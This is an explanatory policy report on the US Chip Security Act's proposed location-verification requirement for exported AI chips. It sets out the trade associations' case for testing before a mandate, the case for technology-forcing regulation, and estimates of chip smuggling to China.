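# Industry opposition to AI chip governance and the demand that a technology be proven at scale before it is required

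## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over it

The Chip Security Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would require companies to equip advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips with a way to check their location before exporting them. Its sponsors want to stop smugglers from moving the chips to China. Trade associations for the semiconductor and wider technology industries oppose the bill, partly because nobody has yet shown that the checks work across the world's data centres. They want that evidence before Congress makes the technology compulsory. Manufacturers have made similar demands about other proposed legal requirements for products. Although some evidence is worth waiting for, other evidence cannot exist until a law or a large customer causes somebody to install the technology.

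### Chips, export controls and diversion

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers use thousands of them together, first to train an AI system and then to run it for users. The American company Nvidia is the leading maker, and its H100, H200 and Blackwell chips come up throughout the dispute.

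Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China. The Commerce Department decides which sales may go ahead, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rules. One motive is military. Legislators in both parties worry that Beijing could use the chips to strengthen its armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Another motive is to preserve the American lead in AI. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which campaigns for the bill, quotes the former US official Chris McGuire, who estimated that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as the best from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. An advocate of the bill chose that figure, but Chinese AI companies have also often named a shortage of chips as their main obstacle.

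The rules on which chips can be sold to China change over time. In December 2025 President Donald Trump's administration agreed to allow sales of the H200, and by the end of May 2026 it had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. It has not extended that permission to Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer.

Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor holds lawfully imported chips in Malaysia or another third country. Smugglers relabel the chips and ship them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may hold a handful of GPUs or 10,000.

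Nobody outside the trade knows its full size, but the reported cases are large. The Financial Times found that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China by such routes in three months. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips there, according to NBC News Clone's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, an adapted copy of an NBC News story. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He conceded under oath in closed-door questioning in Congress on 1 December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that the company had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer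 it expected to divert them.

Some Chinese firms get the same computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from data centres in other countries. The chips don't move, so a location check would find nothing wrong. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would address such rentals.

BIS has few resources for tackling diversion itself, and its staff have to follow a trail that runs through many companies and several countries. Location verification, meaning any method of checking that an exported chip is where its exporter says it is, would give them something to check after the sale. The bill does not specify a method. Its advocates most often discuss ping-based verification, in which a server at a known place measures how long the chip takes to answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The chip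 also proves its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, a step that engineers call attestation, so that another machine cannot easily answer in its place.

### The bill's course through Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 8 May 2025. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Export licence holders would also have to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version, which was introduced on 15 May with the same deadline.

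Critics objected early to the 180-day timetable, calling it unrealistic because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. IAPS looked at features already present in Nvidia's processors and estimated that a rollout might take as little as six months. The first estimate is for a redesign and the second is for an update to existing hardware, and much of the later argument is about which of these the law would require in practice.

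On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which was handling the bill. They called its requirements "not validated at a global deployment scale" and asked that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, lead a review first. Legislators were already reworking the text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft replacement, is dated six days before the letter. The same month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. The administration thus supported the technology in general terms without committing to a mandate.

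The bill then stayed in committee for eight months while criminal cases accumulated. When the Justice Department announced an indictment for chip smuggling on 20 November 2025, John Moolenaar, a sponsor and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), called the bill "urgently needed". On 2 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, responded to the sponsors in a statement reproduced in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. He said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". Later that month, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

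A week after that indictment, on 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill. Reports of the vote conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published the same day, reports a voice vote, but the list of official actions in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives a recorded vote of 42 to 0, as does NBC's later story. The recorded vote is better supported. The committee approved the bill "in the nature of a substitute", which means members replaced the original text with a new one.

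The full House did not take up the bill on its own. Its supporters turned instead to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century and which therefore often carries measures that might never reach a separate vote. In mid-July 2026, as Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported, senators were preparing to fold in three export-control bills together:

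- the Chip Security Act;
- the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in sales of advanced chips to China;
- the Match Act, which would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill on 14 July over military action involving Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, without comparable chip provisions. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) still had only a Senate committee's version to compare with the House's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Accounts from November differ on whether the chip measures were already in the Senate bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense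 bill* describes all three bills as already part of the Senate version, while Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, placed the chip curbs in a proposed Senate amendment as of 23 November.

A scandal gave the bills their final push, without any new test of the technology. In November Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US intelligence had reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. Beijing rejects the claim, and Huang has testified that he never believed it. She had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over possible chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Leaders of both parties then called for tighter limits on chip exports.

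On Thursday 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the three bills in the final defence package. The Bloomberg reporter Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, wrote that House and Senate leaders had already given their approval and that only Scott's consent was still needed. Her sources said the bills had changed little, and they expected the package to come out "as soon as this week". As of 4 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Eastland describes a requirement for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which sounds broader than the location verification in the 2025 text. It will not be clear whether the 180-day deadline survives until the final text is published.

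### Who stands where

The signatories of the July 2025 letter represented more than chipmakers. They were the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, CTIA (which represents the wireless industry), the Cybersecurity Coalition, TechNet and the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has the most direct stake. Isaacs (2025), one of its vice presidents, told a Senate committee that it represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue. All seven associations say they oppose diversion, but they object to the proposed remedy.

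Nvidia's position has shifted. In 2025 it declined to endorse the bill. After Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its processors, it also said publicly that the chips contained no "kill switches" or backdoors. It worried that foreign customers would stop trusting chips that report their location. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to run its own tracking software. According to a Reuters explainer carried by The Standard, Nvidia also signalled that it might support government limits on exports to US adversaries. The announcement came in the same week as Huang's appearances before Congress, which suggests it was partly a response to political pressure.

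Other companies want the mandate. In June 2026 six firms, including the location-checking company GeoComply, wrote to congressional leaders that the requirements were "technically feasible" and would lead to faster export approvals and larger sales. The six firms would probably gain business from the law, while the chipmakers would bear its costs, and neither side's claims about feasibility are a substitute for test results.

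The bill has had support from both parties in Congress since its introduction, and more than thirty House members have cosponsored it. They argue that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling through inspection and paperwork alone. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

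The administration's position has been less clear. It called for exploring location verification in July 2025, then loosened the controls five months later. By November 2026, the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act and officials had given technical comments on the Match Act. Trump had not spoken in favour of any of the three bills.

China's government opposes them all. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said in July 2026 that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains served nobody's interest, and urged the United States to stop blocking Chinese companies.

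### What validation at scale means

Validation at scale is evidence that a technology works across a large, varied, real-world deployment. A laboratory demonstration shows only that the mechanism can work under conditions the experimenter chose. Researchers have already done this for ping-based verification, using Nvidia H100 chips and servers from Google's cloud service. A pilot puts the technology into working data centres, but in small numbers, for a limited time and usually with operators who have agreed to cooperate. Independent certification establishes that a product meets a written standard. An outside body tests the product, and can do this before the maker has sold any units.

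A small trial can miss problems that appear at scale. Suppose a location check wrongly flags one chip in every 10,000. A pilot with 1,000 chips would have about a 90% chance of completing a round of checks without a false alarm. Ten million chips would produce about 1,000 false alarms in each round, and somebody would have to investigate every one. Wide deployment also attracts attackers, because smugglers have little reason to try to defeat a check until it is on the chips they want to move.

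The seven associations did not say in their letter how many chips, how long a trial or what error rate would satisfy them. A government or company can commission a demonstration, pilot or certification in advance, but validation at scale requires someone to install the technology in very large numbers. The parties disagree about whether Congress should wait for that.

The trade associations argue that Congress should not require location checks until engineers have agreed on standards for them and real-world testing has shown them to be secure and scalable. Supporters of an immediate mandate argue that the technology is ready enough to start with, that diversion is already doing harm, and that chipmakers have little reason to deploy the checks widely until the law requires it. Supporters of a staged mandate want Congress to commit to the requirement now but phase it in, with studies, limited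 coverage or waivers before it applies in full.

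## The case for testing before a mandate

The trade associations' July 2025 letter is the most complete statement of the industry's case for testing. The signatories wanted the standards and the real-world testing to be complete "before enactment into law". They did not propose that Congress pass a law now and delay the duty to comply until results came in.

They were responding to the bill as introduced in May 2025, with its 180-day deadline. Legislators have since changed it in ways that meet some of the objections. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets out a detailed later version, which Huizenga tried without success to add to the House's defence package on 28 June. The final wording may differ again.

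### Scale and the limits of a demonstration

The associations wrote that demonstrations in "closed, highly controlled settings" do not reflect the complexity of a large deployment. This is a sound engineering argument. In thousands of working data centres, a location check would run into firewalls, congested links, old firmware and operators with no interest in helping. A slow reply from a chip in the right country may look much like a reply from a smuggled chip. How often that would happen depends on conditions that no laboratory fully reproduces.

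The letter describes the task as covering "tens of millions of chips and AI servers", including those already in circulation. That overstates what the bill would cover at the start. The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre falls outside it as long as it stays there. Coverage would grow as new chips shipped. Huizenga's amendment also addresses false alarms. Companies might have to report any chip whose location the check fails to confirm, but the rule would have to take into account the time they reasonably need to investigate or repair the fault. This would limit the harm if the check works badly at first, but it doesn't show that the check will work well.

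A more specific objection concerns data centres with no internet connection, or only an occasional one. Operators often isolate sensitive systems in this way, a practice called air-gapping. A server cannot verify a chip's location by timing its reply if it cannot reach the chip. This was a serious problem for the 2025 text, which required location verification on every chip.

The later versions largely solve the problem by accepting other kinds of check. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the version the House committee approved in March, mentions on-site audits and legal declarations alongside location trackers. Huizenga's amendment would allow periodic inventories at the customer's approved site. It would also let a company periodically confirm that all of its chips are accounted for, if the company is headquartered in the US or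 the Commerce Secretary considers it reliable.

These alternatives also have weaknesses. On-site inspections work but take a lot of labour, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which recommends keeping them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but a smuggler could stage one or fake the footage with AI. Regulators would also have to stop customers from claiming to be disconnected just to get an easier check.

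### Attackers and security flaws

The associations also objected that nobody had tested the technology against people trying to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that opposes the bill, says some methods rely on the device's own report of its location or on the layout of the network around it, both of which an attacker can easily fake. It says methods that measure delay, such as ping-based verification, are complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position.

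Export enforcement usually requires knowing only which country a chip is in, though a rough location estimate is less useful near a border. A location check may also deter smugglers even if it can be beaten. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software or firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still strongly deter large projects, whose operators would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

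That explains why an imperfect check might be worth having, but not how imperfect this one is. Security researchers could learn a good deal about its flaws by trying to break it before any rule took effect. They would need some chips, a few servers and time, but not a global deployment. The associations' request for adversarial testing is therefore one of the most reasonable in the letter.

Even a correct location can be hard to interpret. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might belong to a Google or Microsoft cloud region or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. The associations also pointed to remote rentals, which a location check cannot detect, and to Chinese firms that send people abroad to use American chips. The Commerce Department has begun to deal with remote use separately, through rules issued in November 2026.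 A location check can also be useful without revealing who is using the chips.

Another security worry is that the check itself could make chips less safe, because any feature that responds to outside messages gives attackers one more possible way in. American and allied customers buy the same chips, so an attacker who found a flaw might locate or disable processors in military or government systems. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that older chips could keep such flaws for years, and that the mechanisms would need extra components, power and processing time.

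Huizenga's amendment responds to several of these points. It does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require physical changes to hardware or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. It covers only products meant for data centres, and only outside the United States. Those limits might not protect American users if manufacturers installed the same firmware on every chip. An independent security review before release would help protect them, and like adversarial testing, it could start small.

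### From "untested" to "potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), Neuffer's response to the sponsors in March, made a stronger claim by adding "potentially infeasible" to "untested". The addition means that the technology might be impossible to build or use as the law requires, rather than just unproven. Neuffer did not name the technical obstacle or repeat the request for a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He offered only to explore approaches with Congress.

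Representative Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster sponsors the bill and says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for confirmation, so his account deserves some caution. If he is right, it weakens the claim that the checks may be infeasible, but it doesn't show that they have been tested. A company can be confident of building something without knowing how it will perform in thousands of data centres.

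### Other enforcement first

The associations asked Congress to strengthen ordinary enforcement before turning to technology. They said that many of their companies already do more than the law requires to prevent diversion, and that enforcement agencies had asked for more resources. They argued that a legal requirement for a particular technology should be "a tool of last resort". More investigators would be useful whether or not location checks work, and Congress could fund them without affecting chip design.

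But the two measures can work together. Investigators need leads, and a chip that stops responding or responds too slowly would provide one. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill itself to create work for about ten more full-time staff at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The letter also gives no criteria for deciding when the last resort is needed, so each new smuggling case can be used to argue for more enforcement funding as easily as for a mandate.

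The letter warns of "steep costs" for industry but gives no figure. The budget office estimated that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the $214 million threshold in federal law, but that mandate covers only giving information to the government. The estimate leaves out the cost of the checks themselves because companies already need a licence to export these chips, and the law does not count new licence conditions as mandates. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, says a September 2026 analysis by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found the ping-based method the cheapest of the options, though this ranking does not show that any of them is cheap.

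The associations instead proposed a review led by NIST, which has long experience evaluating security technology. The review would draw on industry, academia and government. A common specification could also prevent manufacturers from building incompatible systems.

Huizenga's amendment adopts part of this idea. It would have the Commerce Secretary study the available mechanisms and their costs, consult industry and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment. It does not name NIST, but the Secretary could assign the work to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The main difference is that the associations wanted the review before Congress decided whether to legislate at all, to inform that decision, while the amendment would use it to decide what the rule should contain.

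### The trust of foreign customers

The industry also argues that a mandate would make foreign customers suspicious of American chips. An example came on 31 July 2025, ten days after the associations' letter, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that the company was allowed to sell there. Fortune (2025) reported that officials demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections.

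China's regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). It also said US experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. A bill still in committee had already caused trouble for the company in a large market. But Beijing opposes the export controls, so its regulator's complaint is weak evidence of what buyers in Europe, the Gulf or South-East Asia would think.

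Nvidia replied publicly with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. He argued that a kill switch, meaning a control that disables a chip remotely, would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, as a warning. Reber opposed remote disabling but did not object to optional monitoring software that customers knowingly use and control. He did not discuss how a location check would work.

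Supporters of the bill say it would not permit what Nvidia fears. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* states that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. That claim goes further than the bill's wording. Under the relevant clause, nothing in the bill may be construed as requiring a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that may hinder what the chip can do, but the clause does not ban such mechanisms in general.

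Customers may also worry that stricter rules will follow. Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. A foreign buyer who knows of that plan has some reason to see location checks as a first step, even if the current bill omits stricter measures.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, made the broadest version of the argument as the House committee prepared to consider the bill. ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". ITI was also troubled by the bill's reference to "workload verification methods", which could mean telling the US government what tasks a customer runs. That phrase does not appear in Huizenga's June amendment. ITI concedes that allies'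 existing worries about American technology are unfounded, but such worries can still reduce sales.

ITI does not estimate how many sales are at risk. Nvidia's conduct suggests that it now considers the risk bearable, at least for some customers. It requires certain foreign cloud providers to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which will verify the chips' location for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location but objects to the government requiring it. A customer whose data ends up in a government audit may see little difference between a company's requirement and the government's.

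*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports the views of the vice president of global sales at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia. He said the company would adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped customers get approval for chips, but he feared that new export rules would slow down honest buyers. He is only one seller, and his customers need American permission to buy the chips at all.

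An independent review could reassure customers that a location check contains no backdoor, but testing would not help if they object to Washington knowing where their chips are. That objection is more a reason to oppose a mandate altogether, or to negotiate its terms with allies, than a reason to delay one for a trial.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out the general reasoning for delay in 1974, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. An owner who leaves wild land alone can still develop it later, when more is known about the benefits, but building now destroys the wilderness even if the project turns out to be a mistake. Building now is therefore worthwhile only if the expected gain is more than small, even for an owner who does not mind risk. Arrow and Fisher called the additional value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option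 value".

Delaying a chip mandate to run a trial makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *D*. Here, *p* is the chance that the trial would reveal a serious fault and lead Congress to change course, *L* is the part of the loss from mandating the faulty design that later repairs could not recover, and *D* is the expected harm from the diversion that an immediate mandate would have prevented during the wait.

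The industry's strongest claims concern *L*. Engineers can correct faulty firmware with an update, but a hardware redesign would be much harder to reverse. Lost customers may be even harder to win back, because a country that builds its data centres around Chinese chips will also train its engineers and write its software for them. The risk of losing these customers is the strongest reason for waiting that the argument about trust offers, provided that the trial could reveal something that would keep them.

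Diversion is hard to reverse too. The United States is unlikely to recover a chip that has reached a Chinese data centre, and it cannot undo the work done on it. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore applies to both sides of the decision and does not automatically favour delay.

An early mandate can also entrench the wrong technology, which economists call lock-in. Once companies have built servers, software and audit procedures around one method, a better method must be worth the cost of replacing them all. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the 2025 bill, which called for techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, and Huizenga's amendment keeps that phrase. That wording protects manufacturers from being ordered to do the impossible, but it also ties the first rule to the technology that exists on that day.

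Congress can reduce the danger by specifying the result and leaving the method open. Huizenga's amendment largely does this. It calls for reliable verification that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, allows several methods, and provides for further assessments starting no later than two years after enactment. The Secretary could then require improved mechanisms, though manufacturers would still bear the cost of switching to them.

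### What the letter leaves open

Waiting is useful only if someone will produce the missing information. The associations asked for thorough testing in real-world environments, but they did not offer to run a trial or say who should pay for one. NIST could write a standard and test samples against it, but a trial across the world's data centres would need chipmakers to supply the software and their customers to install it, and the letter commits neither group to taking part. It also sets no deadline for the review, so Congress would have no fixed date for returning to the question.

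The associations also did not say how large an adequate trial would be. Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence now monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is far more than a laboratory demonstration but only about 1% of even ten million chips. The associations could accept this as the real-world test they asked for, or they could reasonably reply that those operators were willing users and that the tool has not yet been tested against a determined smuggler.

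## The case for a mandate before full-scale proof

Nobody has offered to run the global trial that the trade associations want. Supporters of an immediate mandate don't find this surprising, because the companies best placed to run it would gain little if it succeeded. They want Congress to set a deadline first, so that manufacturers have a reason to do the work. This resembles technology-forcing regulation, in which a government sets a standard that existing commercial technology cannot meet, so that firms develop technology that can. In the best-known example, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to American cars in the 1970s to meet new pollution limits.

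### Why a deadline can change what firms build

A chipmaker that adds a location check pays for the engineering and risks annoying its customers. The main benefit is less diversion, which helps the public, but buyers will not pay extra for it. The chipmaker may therefore have no commercial reason to build the check, even if the public benefit is much larger than the cost.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes the harsher accusation that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that they "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". The case for a mandate doesn't require this to be true. When chips are scarce, a manufacturer that turns away a smuggler can sell to somebody else, so smuggling may add little to its profits, but the manufacturer would still have no reason to pay for the check.

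A mandate with a deadline can give a firm reason to build a check that it would not build for commercial gain alone. Suppose the check costs the firm *c* and brings it a commercial gain of *b*. Without a mandate, the firm builds the check only if *b* is greater than *c*. With one, it builds the check if *b* + *q* × *R* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the government enforces the deadline and *R* is what the firm would lose by missing it. Under the Chip Security Act, *R* could be very large, because a company could not export a covered chip without an approved check. If the check cost $100 million, brought no commercial gain and protected $10 billion of exports (all invented figures), a chance of enforcement above 1% would be enough to justify building it.

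A deadline can also lead manufacturers to disclose what they know. They understand their own chips better than Congress does, and a company that opposes a requirement has little reason to volunteer that it could comply. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". According to Newsroom America, the private assurance that Representative Foster says he received went further than anything the company had said publicly.

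Nvidia has changed its behaviour under pressure. In May 2025 it publicly claimed that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Eighteen months later it announced that certain foreign cloud providers would have to run its tracking software. Supporters of a mandate can cite this as evidence that the threat of a law works, while opponents can say it makes the law unnecessary.

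In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argued that Nvidia's location monitoring was not enough because customers could choose whether to use it. A smuggler would decline. Nvidia's later requirement solves part of this problem, but it applies only to providers the company selects, and the company could withdraw it.

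### What supporters say already exists

Supporters say manufacturers would have little to invent. Dorsey points out that advanced chips can already prove their identity through attestation. The Action Fund adds that Nvidia markets this as a security feature and that major cloud providers use it to check that nobody has tampered with their computing work. A location check would reuse the same proof of identity.

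Much of the remaining work is software. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that a software-only check based on signal delays seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a chip exchanging signals with a dozen or more servers in different places, which locates it with a median error of about 60 miles. A small team of software engineers built the H100 demonstration in a few weeks. Dorsey explains that an attacker can only delay a signal, so interference enlarges the area where the chip might be, and an area too large to rule out China would be a warning sign.

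The foundation also suggests that an update could in principle make it possible to locate Nvidia chips already abroad, which would extend the checks far beyond new exports. But someone would have to install the update, and smugglers have a strong reason not to.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks AI chips across its data centres for security. But Google controls the buildings and the network as well as the chips, while an export check would have to work even when the person holding the chip wants it to fail.

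Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". Supporters are asking for something less demanding, such as an occasional check that could confirm which country a chip is in. The Action Fund says companies would keep the data themselves unless they had a problem to report.

Supporters also stress that the bill does not prescribe a method. Dorsey says companies would choose their own, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the version the House committee approved in March 2026 as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman has no legal training, though the bill's text does make the Commerce Secretary responsible for imposing the requirement.

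This flexibility makes the bill easier to comply with but less likely to force new technology. A company that could satisfy the rule with scheduled visits might never develop an automatic check. Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be unannounced, so a customer could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors came.

The Commerce Department could reduce this problem by limiting which methods count. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that he and his colleagues recommend officials initially accept any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories they reviewed, only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria.

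If supporters are right about the technology, the bill would mostly force companies to deploy existing technology rather than invent something new. The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require checks, and only "to the maximum extent practicable", so officials would struggle to punish a manufacturer for failing to achieve a technical breakthrough. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has separately proposed verification methods that it thinks companies could implement in about a year.

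### Sales, sponsors and suppliers

The bill's sponsors also argue that manufacturers could benefit from the checks. In a letter of 20 March, two lead sponsors asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to begin carrying out some of the bill's provisions (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). They conceded that "no tool is foolproof" but said better safeguards against diversion would open new markets.

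The Action Fund reasons that if officials cannot tell where chips go after export, they have to either block sales to places with a high risk of smuggling or accept that some chips will reach China. Checks would let them approve more sales to trusted buyers. If officials did approve more, *b* would rise and manufacturers would have a commercial reason to cooperate. Huizenga's June amendment would have the Commerce Secretary develop incentives for the whole industry to adopt the technology, though it would not guarantee approval for any particular sale.

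The mandate would create a market for other companies too. The six firms that endorsed the bill in June 2026 work in tracking technology, according to *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD. In *Location verification for export controls*, GeoComply, one of the six, presents export controls as a new use for its existing business. The company also co-published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026), which urges Congress to pass the bill.

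Other supporters have no such products to sell. FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (17 June 2026) asks for mandatory location verification and mandatory reporting of potential diversion. Like the sponsors, the coalition relies heavily on evidence that smuggling is already widespread.

### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate. It estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Newer Blackwell chips count as more than one, so the 660,000 corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips. The smuggled chips would provide roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

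Epoch made two separate estimates of chip smuggling and combined them. For the first, it listed alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, then added an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers. Both calculations used random draws for the uncertain inputs. The median was about 530,000 H100-equivalents for the diversion estimate and about 700,000 for the resale estimate.

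Estimates of total smuggling depend heavily on the share that investigators detect. Epoch's central assumption is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note gives 10% to 60%. If investigators had found 100,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the total would be one million at a detection rate of 10% but 125,000 at 80%.

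Other researchers have reached similar figures, but not independently. The Center for a New American Security estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* uses the same central figure. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the Center's estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and Epoch used part of the Center's method in its own estimate.

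Direct counts are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese university and research purchases between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips that appeared by name in the available records.

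Nvidia disputes the importance of smuggling. A spokesperson said diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), which does not specify the total. Court cases leave out smuggling that prosecutors have not discovered or charged. The allegations on Epoch's list, many of them unproven, add up to about a quarter of the computing power that China imported legally or produced itself.

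Newer evidence suggests that Chinese developers used restricted chips in 2026. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* reports that the researcher Will Depue found traces of Blackwell chips in six models from four Chinese companies. The traces indicate which kind of chip generated a model's starting values, but not where that chip was, so the developers might have rented it in another country.

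### What location checks might have caught

Even a very quick mandate would have come too late for most of the chips in Epoch's estimate. If Congress had passed the original bill on 8 May 2025, the day Cotton introduced it, the 180-day deadline would have fallen on 4 November, and the estimate covers smuggling only until the end of that year. The 660,000 figure therefore shows the size of the problem but greatly overstates how much smuggling Congress could have prevented by acting sooner.

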